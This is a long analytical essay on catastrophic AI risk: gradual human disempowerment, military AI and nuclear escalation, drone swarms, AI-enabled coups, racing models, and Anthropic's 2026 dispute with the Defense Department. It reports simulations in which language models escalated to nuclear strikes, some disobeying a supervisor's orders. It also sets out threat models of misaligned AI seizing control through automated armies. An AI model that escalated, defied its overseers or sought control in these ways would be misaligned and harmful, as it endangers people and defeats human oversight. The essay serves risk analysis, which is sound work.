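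States depend on citizens for taxes, labour and military service. Countries funded by oil need their taxpayers less, and Kulveit and colleagues observe that citizens there tend to be less involved in politics. Profits from AI could have the same effect almost everywhere. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft, interpret and carry out laws. Voters would find it harder to understand the government's decisions, and it would lose less by ignoring them.

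These changes would reinforce one another. Companies that made money from AI could spend some of it lobbying for fewer restrictions, and governments that taxed their profits would have a reason to agree. AI-written news and entertainment could make the result seem normal. Eventually, people might be unable to command resources or influence any important decision. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction, because keeping billions of people alive takes a great deal of land and energy that other users would want.

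Any estimate of how likely humanity is to lose control gradually is a guess. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, through pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all three. Vermeer notes that forecasters often put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0 and 10%. Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but give no probability, so their paper is little help in choosing between these estimates.

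The scenario does not require misalignment in the usual sense. People could lose control through the combined effect of AI systems that each did exactly what their users asked. Chin therefore classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has proposed a related idea, the accumulative hypothesis, in which damage from AI builds up until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. That event could be a war, but it could also be a financial crash, and Kulveit and colleagues' version does not need a trigger.

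### Whether people would stop it

People would presumably notice that they were losing their jobs and influence, and might vote to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. In the relative case, people might also see little to complain about, since the economy would be growing and public services might be improving.

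The tobacco example can support the opposite conclusion. The industry delayed restrictions on smoking for a long time, but many governments eventually imposed them. AI would probably be harder to restrict because governments would rely on it for much of their revenue and administration. Any country that held back might also fall behind the others. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenue to support people. However, they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps unless many countries adopt them.

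The most obvious remedy for lost wages is for a government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would prevent absolute disempowerment for as long as it lasted. Kulveit and colleagues object that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. They make the same point about checks and balances in general, arguing that a state can use the powers that restrain companies against its own citizens if it stops serving them. They seem right that a state that depended less on its citizens would be pushed away from serving them, but their argument doesn't establish how strong that push would be. Norway has earned a great deal from oil for decades and is still a democracy, which suggests that good institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives.

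Share ownership might protect people too, since the owners of AI companies would receive the profits. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landowners began the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. If owners did keep control of their AI, a few people would hold power, which might be terrible for everyone else but would not be a loss of control to machines. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that even the owners could keep control, because AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. This is convincing for everyday decisions but less so for the biggest ones, since shareholders today can replace a company's management without following most of what the company does.

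*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The assumption needs defending, because the process could easily disrupt itself. If millions of people lost their incomes within a few years, banks might fail, people might riot, or voters might elect a government that banned the technology. Chip factories and data centres need a stable society at least as much as other businesses do. But an interruption would prevent permanent disempowerment only if people used it to change course, because companies would still have the same reasons to replace workers once order returned.

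The claim that the loss of human control would be permanent has the least support. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss "effectively irreversible", but they also list as an open research question the thresholds beyond which people could not recover their influence. If the economy stopped serving people for 20 years and then came back under their control, the result would be immense suffering but not an existential catastrophe. Anyone who argues that recovery would be impossible has to explain why people could not rebel.

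### What automated armies change

Armed forces matter to gradual disempowerment mainly because they affect whether people could rebel. Governments rely on soldiers, police officers and intelligence staff to hold power, and Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this reliance ties governments to the population. A government that mistreats its security forces, or the communities they come from, risks a coup or may find that nobody defends it. Individual soldiers and officers can also refuse orders, such as an order to fire on a crowd.

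Machines could remove both restraints. A government with autonomous weapons would need fewer soldiers, and one with good enough surveillance might break up a protest before it began. Military service is also one of the reasons states have needed their citizens. Governments that wanted motivated armies had an incentive to extend political rights, and that incentive would disappear if machines replaced human soldiers.

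Someone could therefore argue that gradual disempowerment depends on military use. On this view, as long as armies consist of people, citizens have a last resort and no loss of control can be permanent. This is a better argument for dependence than any scenario in which robots turn on their makers, because it rests on something that only the security forces can do.

Human soldiers provide less protection than this argument implies. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments with oil money use it to keep their armed forces loyal, and AI profits could buy loyalty in the same way. A well-paid human army can keep a government in power against citizens the government does not need. Police forces and internet companies also do much of the surveillance that prevents revolts, so a ban on military machine learning would not stop this surveillance.

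A revolution might not restore human control even if the soldiers joined it. The new government would take over a country where AI ran the farms, hospitals and power stations, and where few people still knew how to do that work. It would have to keep the AI running or let people go hungry while they relearned the jobs. It would also face the same foreign competitors as the old government, and the same pressure to let machines decide.

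Automated armies would therefore make gradual disempowerment harder to reverse, which makes them a risk factor, possibly a large one where soldiers might otherwise have sided with the public. They are not a necessary condition, because people could also lose the ability to reverse disempowerment by depending on civilian AI for food, income and government. Nobody has shown that this dependence would become permanent. But anyone who claims that military use is necessary would have to show that people could always escape this dependence as long as their armies didn't use machine learning.

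## Catastrophes that run through armed forces

Automated armies could make a slow loss of control harder to reverse, but armed forces might also cause a catastrophe directly. AI could help start a nuclear war. Swarms of small armed drones could kill enormous numbers of people. A few people could use automated forces to seize a state. A misaligned AI system could use weapons it already controlled against people. Only the last of these requires AI that acts against the wishes of the people in charge of it.

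Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, observe that most research on catastrophic risks from AI concerns future systems that companies or laboratories develop outside defence. They examine whether military AI could cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years. That is about one in every 8,200 people, so the threshold is far lower than for an existential catastrophe. They think military AI is most likely to cause a global catastrophe through nuclear weapons.

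### Six ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war

Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear escalation more likely:

1. A state could let AI authorise a launch, or let it choose the targets after a person has ordered one. The Soviet Union came close to this with Perimeter, a system from the late Cold War. Once operators had switched it on in a crisis, it would launch the country's missiles semi-automatically if its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin.
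2. AI could speed up a conflict until leaders had too little time to check a warning. This could happen before anyone deployed the AI, because leaders may rush if they merely believe that an enemy has it.
3. AI could fail in a system that nuclear forces rely on, such as an electricity grid, an intelligence database or a vehicle that carries warheads.
4. People could use AI to spread false information, which would make it harder for leaders to find out what was happening.
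5. Attackers could use AI to break into the networks that carry warnings and orders. Even an attack on ordinary military computers could cause alarm if nuclear forces used the same ones.
6. AI could make nuclear forces easier to find, for instance by helping naval drones to track submarines. The country that owned the submarines might then fear a surprise attack, and its rival might find such an attack more attractive.

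Some of these wars would be deliberate. A government that thought it had located all of its enemy's submarines might choose to strike first. But most of the wars on the list would start through error or deception. Leaders could act on a false report, an outsider could trick two countries into attacking each other, or a series of human and mechanical errors could launch missiles without a valid order.

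These catastrophes don't require advanced AI, let alone misaligned AI. A program can mistake a research rocket for a missile without pursuing any goal. Russian warning crews made roughly that mistake about a Norwegian rocket in 1995, without using machine learning.

Several items on the list don't need military use of machine learning either. A power company's software could fail, terrorists could make the fake recordings, and criminals could attack the network. These cases depend on existing arsenals instead. Giving up machine learning would stop armed forces from using it to automate a launch or hunt submarines, but the other dangers would remain.

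Automated launch decisions are the most alarming danger and probably the least likely. Maas and colleagues found that few states were seriously interested in them, and senior US defence officials have said that a human will always be involved in the decision. There may also be too few reliable images of targets such as mobile missile launchers to train a targeting system. The indirect dangers are harder to rule out because they can arise without any government choosing them. For example, an official who approves new software for a power grid is unlikely to consider how it might affect the risk of nuclear war.

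A nuclear war could be far worse than anything in history without being an existential catastrophe. The US war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet bloc and China alone. Some estimates suggest that even 100 weapons could ruin enough harvests to put two billion people at risk of starvation. RAND still expected survivors. Maas and colleagues report that some analysts expect humanity to survive even if more than 99.99% of people die, while others think the survivors might slowly die out or end up with a much worse society. So the existential danger is mainly that the survivors would fail to recover, and there is very little evidence about this. If the software at fault were a simple image classifier, it would also be hard to call this existential risk from *advanced* AI.

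### How autonomous weapons could widen a war

Autonomous weapons might lead to nuclear war by starting or worsening a conventional war. Aguirre (2020) made this argument in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, written for the Future of Life Institute and addressed to people who worried about existential risk but not about autonomous weapons.

Aguirre's argument concerns what happens when autonomous weapons fight each other. Commanders want their own weapons to be predictable, but an enemy can exploit a weapon that follows simple rules, so they also want it to be flexible and surprising. Each side also gains by reacting faster than the other. Aguirre expects the machines to respond to each other in ways nobody foresaw, too quickly for anyone to intervene.

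A common argument for such weapons is that they spare soldiers' lives. Aguirre's reply is easiest to follow with symbols. Suppose that a war would kill S soldiers and that a nuclear war would kill N people. Replacing the soldiers with machines saves all S of them, but adds d to the probability that the war turns nuclear. The change in expected deaths is then

dN − S

The machines cause more deaths than they prevent if d is greater than S/N. If S is 50,000 soldiers and N is one billion nuclear deaths, the low end of Aguirre's range, the threshold is one in 20,000. Russia's war in Ukraine has killed far more than 50,000 soldiers, but even if S were 500,000, the threshold would be only one in 2,000.

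Aguirre also estimated how many deaths autonomous weapons could cause by making nuclear war more likely. He cited forecasts that put the chance of a nuclear war between major powers over the next few decades between about 0.5% and 20%, and assumed that such a war would kill one to seven billion people. If autonomous weapons raised the chance by a tenth of its present value, the expected number of additional deaths would be between 500,000 and 150 million.

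This shows that a tiny increase in the probability would matter, but not that there would be an increase. Governments may have less reason to retaliate when they lose machines rather than people. In June 2019, Iran shot down an unmanned American drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike because he thought killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate. But Iran might not have fired at a crewed aircraft. If autonomous weapons made nuclear war slightly less likely, d would be negative and the same formula would count strongly in their favour. The argument therefore depends on the sign of d, which nobody has measured.

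### Language models in crisis games

Armed forces already use AI to support decisions, so several researchers have tested how language models behave when put in charge of imaginary countries. In an early experiment by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, the models acted as military or foreign-policy leaders and could choose anything from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model showed some escalation at first. Peaceful actions were more common than aggressive ones, but most of the models occasionally chose violence or nuclear weapons. A 2025 experiment with 12 newer models had similar results. Some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and models with better reasoning were no safer.

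Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran longer games at King's College London. Three commercial models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. The 21 games had 329 turns in total. On each turn, each player predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

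At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened strategic strikes, the kind that would destroy the other country. Each model played 14 sides, because it also played one game against itself. The table shows how often each model reached each level:

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic threat | All-out nuclear war |
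|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column overstates how far GPT-5.2 chose to escalate. Payne had added random accidents that sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, and two of these turned a lesser nuclear action by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once in 21 games. That is too little data to estimate a rate, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 24% of games.

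After a nuclear action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model used any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering, even when it was losing badly.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. With a deadline, its share of wins rose from zero to 75%. Payne suspects that the model learned restraint in training but that pressure could overcome it. He could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of other differences between the scenarios, but the change was large enough to suggest that testing military AI only in calm conditions could miss dangerous behavior.

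The high rates of nuclear use are much weaker evidence about real crises, because Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that made concessions would normally fall behind, and civilian deaths had no effect on who won. The instructions also described one of the leaders as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks, so it is unsurprising that models playing that leader took risks.

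There were no human players for comparison either, and people might also have used nuclear weapons freely in a game that rewarded it. Payne mentions an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were strongly affected by small changes in the scenario.

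*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several of the nine models it studied refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine made a decision when the launch was a move in an academic game. Games may therefore overstate how readily models would recommend a strike if an official asked them openly. But an official who wanted a recommendation could presumably reword the question too.

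Payne says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. A more realistic danger is that a model gives bad advice and a frightened leader follows it. His games cannot show how likely that is, because no human leader takes part in them.

### Swarms of small armed drones

Autonomous weapons could also kill on a large scale without a nuclear war. Aguirre estimated the cost of doing this with drones like those in *Slaughterbots*, each made from a tiny aircraft, a bullet and some smartphone parts. He thought mass production could soon bring the price down to $100 a drone. If half of the drones failed, each death would take two drones, or $200. He doubled that to allow for delivery, which gives $400 a death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths.

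By comparison, an American Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million, according to figures that Maas and colleagues collected. They concluded that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, though not dramatically so. But a country that wants nuclear weapons must first spend billions of dollars developing them and obtain closely guarded material. A government or group that could never do this might still be able to buy drones.

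At $400 a death, killing all 8.2 billion people would cost about $3.3 trillion. This is a little more than the world's governments spend on their armed forces in a year, so an alliance of rich countries could in theory afford it. But the attacker would need 16.4 billion drones, two per person. Maas and colleagues cite a forecast of 9.6 million consumer drone sales in 2030, and at that rate it would take about 1,700 years to make enough. Even at the rate factories make smartphones, a little over a billion a year, it would take more than a decade, and other countries would presumably notice in that time.

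The price of $400 is also an average that would not hold to the end. Suppose the attacker sent two drones after every person at the same time, and each drone had a 50% chance of success. A quarter of humanity, or about two billion people, would survive. To leave fewer than 4,000 survivors, the attacker would need 21 drones per person:

8.2 billion × 0.5^21 ≈ 3,900

The attack would take about 172 billion drones and cost $34 trillion, including delivery. The attacker could save money by sending the drones in waves and aiming each wave only at people still alive. But survivors of the first wave would have time to hide, and a drone with one bullet cannot get through a steel door. The drones' chance of success would soon fall well below 50%.

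Maas and colleagues name further barriers. Very small drones have too little power, range and carrying capacity to do much more than reconnaissance. Larger drones could carry weapons that kill many people at once, but then the supply of those weapons would limit the attack. Terrorists would also struggle to prepare an attack on this scale in secret. Alexey Turchin, whom they cite, thought that swarms could become a global catastrophic risk only if the price of a drone fell below about $1, defences lagged behind, armed forces adopted swarms as a strategic weapon, and more advanced AI arrived late. Even then he didn't expect swarms to threaten human survival directly, although they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war.

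A million deaths is a much more realistic prospect. Killing that many people would take two million drones and $400 million, by Aguirre's figures. In 2023, Maas and colleagues thought it unlikely that swarms would do this in the near future, partly because a 2019 forecast put worldwide purchases of attack drones at only about 2,000 over the following ten years. The war in Ukraine has made that forecast look far too low, since Ukraine alone now builds millions of drones a year, although people still steer most of them. An attacker would still have to bring the drones within range of a million people in several parts of the world, but manufacturing them is no longer much of an obstacle.

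Maas and colleagues mention suggestions that attackers could also use drones to spread chemical, biological or radiological agents, and point out that the scale of the disaster would then depend on the agent. If the agent were a contagious disease, the drones would only start the outbreak. A person could also do that by hand, so the swarm would add little to the danger of extinction.

Drone swarms could carry out a massacre without advanced AI, because each drone only has to find a person and fly towards them. The AI would not have to be misaligned either, since the massacre would be what the attacker wanted. If the attacker were a terrorist group using commercial parts, the swarm would not be a military application, though the group would probably have copied methods that armies developed.

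### Seizing a state without soldiers' consent

Aguirre would classify some autonomous weapons as weapons of mass destruction because one person could use them to kill a great many people without commanding an army. This would also help someone who wanted to seize power.

People who plan a coup usually have to win over some of the officers, and enough soldiers have to obey those officers. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government and failed, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could remove this obstacle. If machines did the work of soldiers, the people who controlled the machines could seize a state without any soldier's agreement.

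Someone could gain that control in several ways. A president could insist that new military systems obey the president personally rather than the law. Someone at the company that trains the systems could give them a secret loyalty, so the army would not know whom its weapons would obey. A few people with exclusive access to the most capable AI could also use it to plan the coup or break into the army's networks.

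One possible safeguard is to build weapons that refuse illegal orders, as the troops in Moscow did. Aguirre noted that people may be unable to correct a weapon that can disobey its user when it goes wrong, but that a weapon that cannot disobey removes one of the things that now prevent atrocities. This dilemma is less severe than it sounds, because engineers could let a weapon refuse to fire without letting it decide to fire, which would be much more dangerous. Governments could also require approval from several institutions before anyone changes whom the weapons obey. These measures would work best if adopted before the forces were automated, because a president who already commanded an obedient army could ignore them.

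A coup of this kind would need fairly advanced AI. Armed drones could replace the troops who storm a parliament, but the new rulers would still depend on mechanics, police officers, tax collectors and technicians, who could go on strike. Only very capable systems could replace most of them. The coup would work best with AI that did exactly what its controllers wanted, so it would not require misaligned AI. Progress in making AI obedient could therefore make coups easier unless somebody also settled whom it should obey.

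A coup has a less obvious path to existential catastrophe. The new rulers would control one country, and others would still have armies and nuclear weapons. They would have to conquer or dominate the rest of the world and then keep power permanently. Automated forces would help them put down revolts and prevent a second coup, but would not stop the rulers from dying or their heirs from quarrelling. A dictator might try to solve this by leaving AI systems in charge of carrying out his wishes forever, but nobody knows whether that would work.

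Some people would dispute whether a permanent human dictatorship counts as an existential catastrophe, since a few members of humanity would still be shaping its future. It could count by Bostrom's standard, because nearly everyone might be permanently worse off. Coups depend on armed forces more than drone massacres do, because whoever takes over a state has to control its army, defeat it or persuade it to stand aside.

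### Takeover through forces that people have automated

Nuclear escalation, drone massacres and coups could all result from AI that obeys its users or makes mistakes, so even someone who thinks AI systems will never seek power has good reason to fear their military use. If misaligned systems do seek power, automated forces would make it much easier for them to gain it.

An AI system that already directed an army's drones could skip most of the recruiting, buying and building that Karnofsky describes, so people would have fewer chances to discover what it was doing. It would also face less resistance, because it would control the army that ought to stop it.

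Suppose, for illustration, that a system without weapons must get through four stages to take over, and that people have a 50% chance of stopping it at each one. Its chance of success is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If military deployment lets it skip two stages, its chance rises to 25%. Military use is therefore a risk factor in this example, making takeover four times as likely to succeed, but it isn't a necessary condition because the system could still succeed by the slower path.

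Automation also makes it easier to organise a mutiny. Human mutineers have to recruit each other one by one, and anyone they approach might report the plot. Thousands of drones running the same model would share its flaws from the start, so they would not need to recruit one another, although they would still need a way to act at the same moment.

A coup could lead to the same result. If people seize power with machines because soldiers would refuse to help them, they have no soldiers left to restrain the machines. If the AI that put them in power were misaligned, it could remove them more easily than it could have removed the government they replaced.

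There is little evidence that military AI would behave this way. The closest example is the 2025 experiment in which AI launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, but that was a simulation. In 60 to 70% of its more aggressive actions in Payne's games, Claude went further than it had announced. But it was deceiving an enemy, which the rules allowed and armies do routinely. Nothing in those results suggests it would have deceived its own side.

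Armed forces are also a long way from handing control to AI. Maas and colleagues quote the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who expected most military uses of AI to be away from the battlefield, in areas such as logistics and training. They add that armies are often slow to adopt new technology, especially after embarrassing failures. An AI system that took over an air base full of drones would have a dangerous force for a few days, but it could not keep fighting unless people or machines refuelled, rearmed and repaired them.

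Automating military support work matters more than it may seem. If an army used autonomous drones but kept human supply crews, those crews could cut off fuel to an AI system that turned against it. If the army had also automated its depots, repair shops and transport, the system would have nearly everything it needed for a long war. A ban on autonomous weapons would not cover any of this support work.

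To cause an existential catastrophe, the system would have to defeat the whole world, and one country's army is rarely strong enough for that. The system would need help from AI systems in other armies, or a military lead so large that no other country could resist. Either would require advanced AI that could plan, hide its intentions and maintain itself. Countries whose forces were still mainly human would be the most reliable opponents, because the system could not subvert their soldiers by attacking a network. This gives every country a strong reason to keep such forces, but a government that expects to lose to a faster enemy may automate them anyway.

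## Military competition as a cause of unsafe AI

Fear that an enemy will build advanced AI first could also lead to a catastrophe in which no army takes part. If governments press their companies to build it quickly, a company might skip safety tests and release a misaligned system that only civilians use.

This argument holds only if competition makes developers less careful and military rivalry adds much to that competition. The second condition is harder to establish because companies also have commercial reasons to hurry.

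### How a race erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that all want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

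A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so they do not care who wins when e is 0 and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5, and both know these numbers. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.6, its score would be 0.2. The weaker team could overtake it by lowering its own safety to just under 0.4, which would give it almost a 40% chance of success, worth about 0.4. Holding back would be worth only 0.3, because the stronger team would succeed 60% of the time and the weaker team values that success at 0.5. The weaker team would therefore overtake, so the stronger team has to give up some safety to stay ahead. If the stronger team lowers its safety to 0.4, the weaker team gets 0.2 whether it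 overtakes or holds back. The stronger team stops there and wins, with a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

In general, if the stronger team leads by Δ, the weaker one holds back as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With the same lead of 0.2, raising the enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 80%. Lowering it to 0.2 removes the danger completely.

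Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge makes the race more dangerous, which surprised them. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams when μ is 1, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have:

| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 56% |
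| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Spying could make a race worse, because a team that knows a rival is just behind may lose unless it gives up a little safety, while a team that knows nothing about its rivals would only slightly improve its chance of winning by doing so. Armstrong and colleagues warn that military secrecy, which might seem to help, can stop teams from building the trust they need for an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that secrecy makes public debate about the risks harder.

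These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster and that every precaution slows a team down. In practice, some safety work improves the product, since customers want a chatbot that does what they ask. The model also assumes that the teams know exactly how large the risk is. Real developers don't, and one who thinks the danger is imaginary will neglect safety even if there is little enmity between the teams.

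Some evidence suggests that people behave roughly as the model predicts. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so and when they were falling behind, and less often when they were ahead. Their general attitude to risk mattered less. These results come from exploratory analyses and need to be replicated. The participants also had much less to lose in a laboratory game than people who could lose a company or a war.

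### What military rivalry adds

Military rivalry could make an AI race more dangerous by increasing the enmity between competitors. A company that loses one market can often enter another, but a government that loses a war may lose everything it cares about. In 2023, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, argued that leaders might accept a risk of extinction to avoid defeat. In their example, military leaders estimate that giving weapons more autonomy brings a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI, while holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war.

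Armstrong and colleagues value victory at 1, catastrophe at 0 and defeat at 1 − e, where e measures enmity towards the rival. Suppose that automating the weapons has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe and otherwise wins the war. Its average value is then 0.9. Holding back leaves the country a 1% chance of winning, so its average value is 1 − 0.99e. Automating is better whenever e is greater than about 0.1. A leader with little enmity could therefore take this gamble, even while believing that extinction is more than nine times as bad as defeat.

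The gamble works only if the enemy doesn't automate too. If both sides do, neither gains much of an advantage and both face the extra danger. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside expect the pressure to automate will grow as AI speeds up warfare. Their percentages are invented, and few real leaders face a 99% chance of defeat, but leaders who wrongly believed they did would take the same gamble.

Military rivalry might also make a race safer if it led a government to merge its country's AI companies into a national project. This would reduce the number of teams, and Armstrong and colleagues found that fewer teams usually means less danger. By their formulas, again with μ at 1, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60% chance of disaster and two national projects with an enmity of 1 have a 50% chance. If everyone's capability is public,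 the chance is about 67% in both cases. In this model, turning a commercial race into a military one therefore raises the risk if the number of teams stays the same, but not necessarily if the number falls.

### China as an argument against regulation

Governments can also weaken safety by refusing to require it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces. A month later, OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Congress then considered, but did not enact, a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US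 states. Supporters warned that without the ban the country would lose the race to China.

Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that deregulation doesn't bring a lasting lead, faster innovation, or better security. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If a rival can catch up that fast, a country gains only a very brief lead by giving up its safeguards. The rival also gives up its safeguards to keep pace, and both countries end up less safe.

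Two countries that would gain almost nothing from racing have a good reason to agree not to race, but this may not persuade either of them to stop first. In the racing model, a leader with a small lead is less careful because taking precautions could let its rival catch up. A country could therefore be afraid to slow down even if it knows that racing will gain it almost nothing.

Abiri also thinks the Regulation Sacrifice survives because it suits powerful people, including technology companies that prefer freedom to accountability. If so, the fear of China is partly an excuse, and companies would oppose regulation even without that fear. They would probably succeed less often, though, because legislators are more likely to give up safety rules for national security than for a company's profits.

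### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over how it could use the company's Claude models. The department had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). But Anthropic did not allow anyone to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

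In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February to allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He did not object to military AI in general. He wrote that Claude was already helping with intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He considered mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic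 values. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons was that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" for them. He thought they might one day be critical to national defence, and had offered to help make them more reliable.

The government responded on 27 February and 3 March by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries. President Trump and Hegseth also ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The formal letter was narrower and applied only to customers' use of Claude in their contracts with the department, according to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026).

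Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two laws to designate it a supply chain risk, and the rulings conflict. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that one designation was illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she noted that, days before calling Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed forcing it to supply its technology. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

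The Defense Department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The September ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it.

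The dispute arose because one general-purpose model can serve both civilians and armed forces. Companies and charities can use Claude to write software or raise donations, and military planners used it to prepare operations. Anthropic made custom versions for national security customers, but it trained those too. A flaw introduced in training could therefore affect both an office and a military headquarters. For the same reason, making the military version safe would require much of the work needed to make the civilian version safe.

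The September ruling may also discourage companies that want military customers from building their own restrictions into models. A developer that can restrict or update a model has a better chance of correcting it when something goes wrong, but the appeals court accepted this kind of influence as evidence of a security risk. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates to it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think the law was aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

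This is pressure to remove a safeguard, but it differs slightly from the pressure in a race. Anthropic's two restrictions limit what customers may do with Claude. They are not tests for misalignment, so a company could drop both and still test its models carefully.

### Whether companies would race without armies

The dispute was also a rough test of how an AI company fares when it loses its main military customer. The contract at stake was worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. On 19 November, eight weeks after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, more than 400 times the contract's maximum value. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, calls this the largest sum any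 company has raised in such an offering.

The comparison is imperfect because a contract brings in revenue while a share sale brings in investment, and some investors may have expected the dispute to end. Anthropic also says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business, so military work and its side effects mattered more to the company than the contract alone suggests. Still, investors gave it an enormous amount of money to continue developing AI while the armed forces were removing its products.

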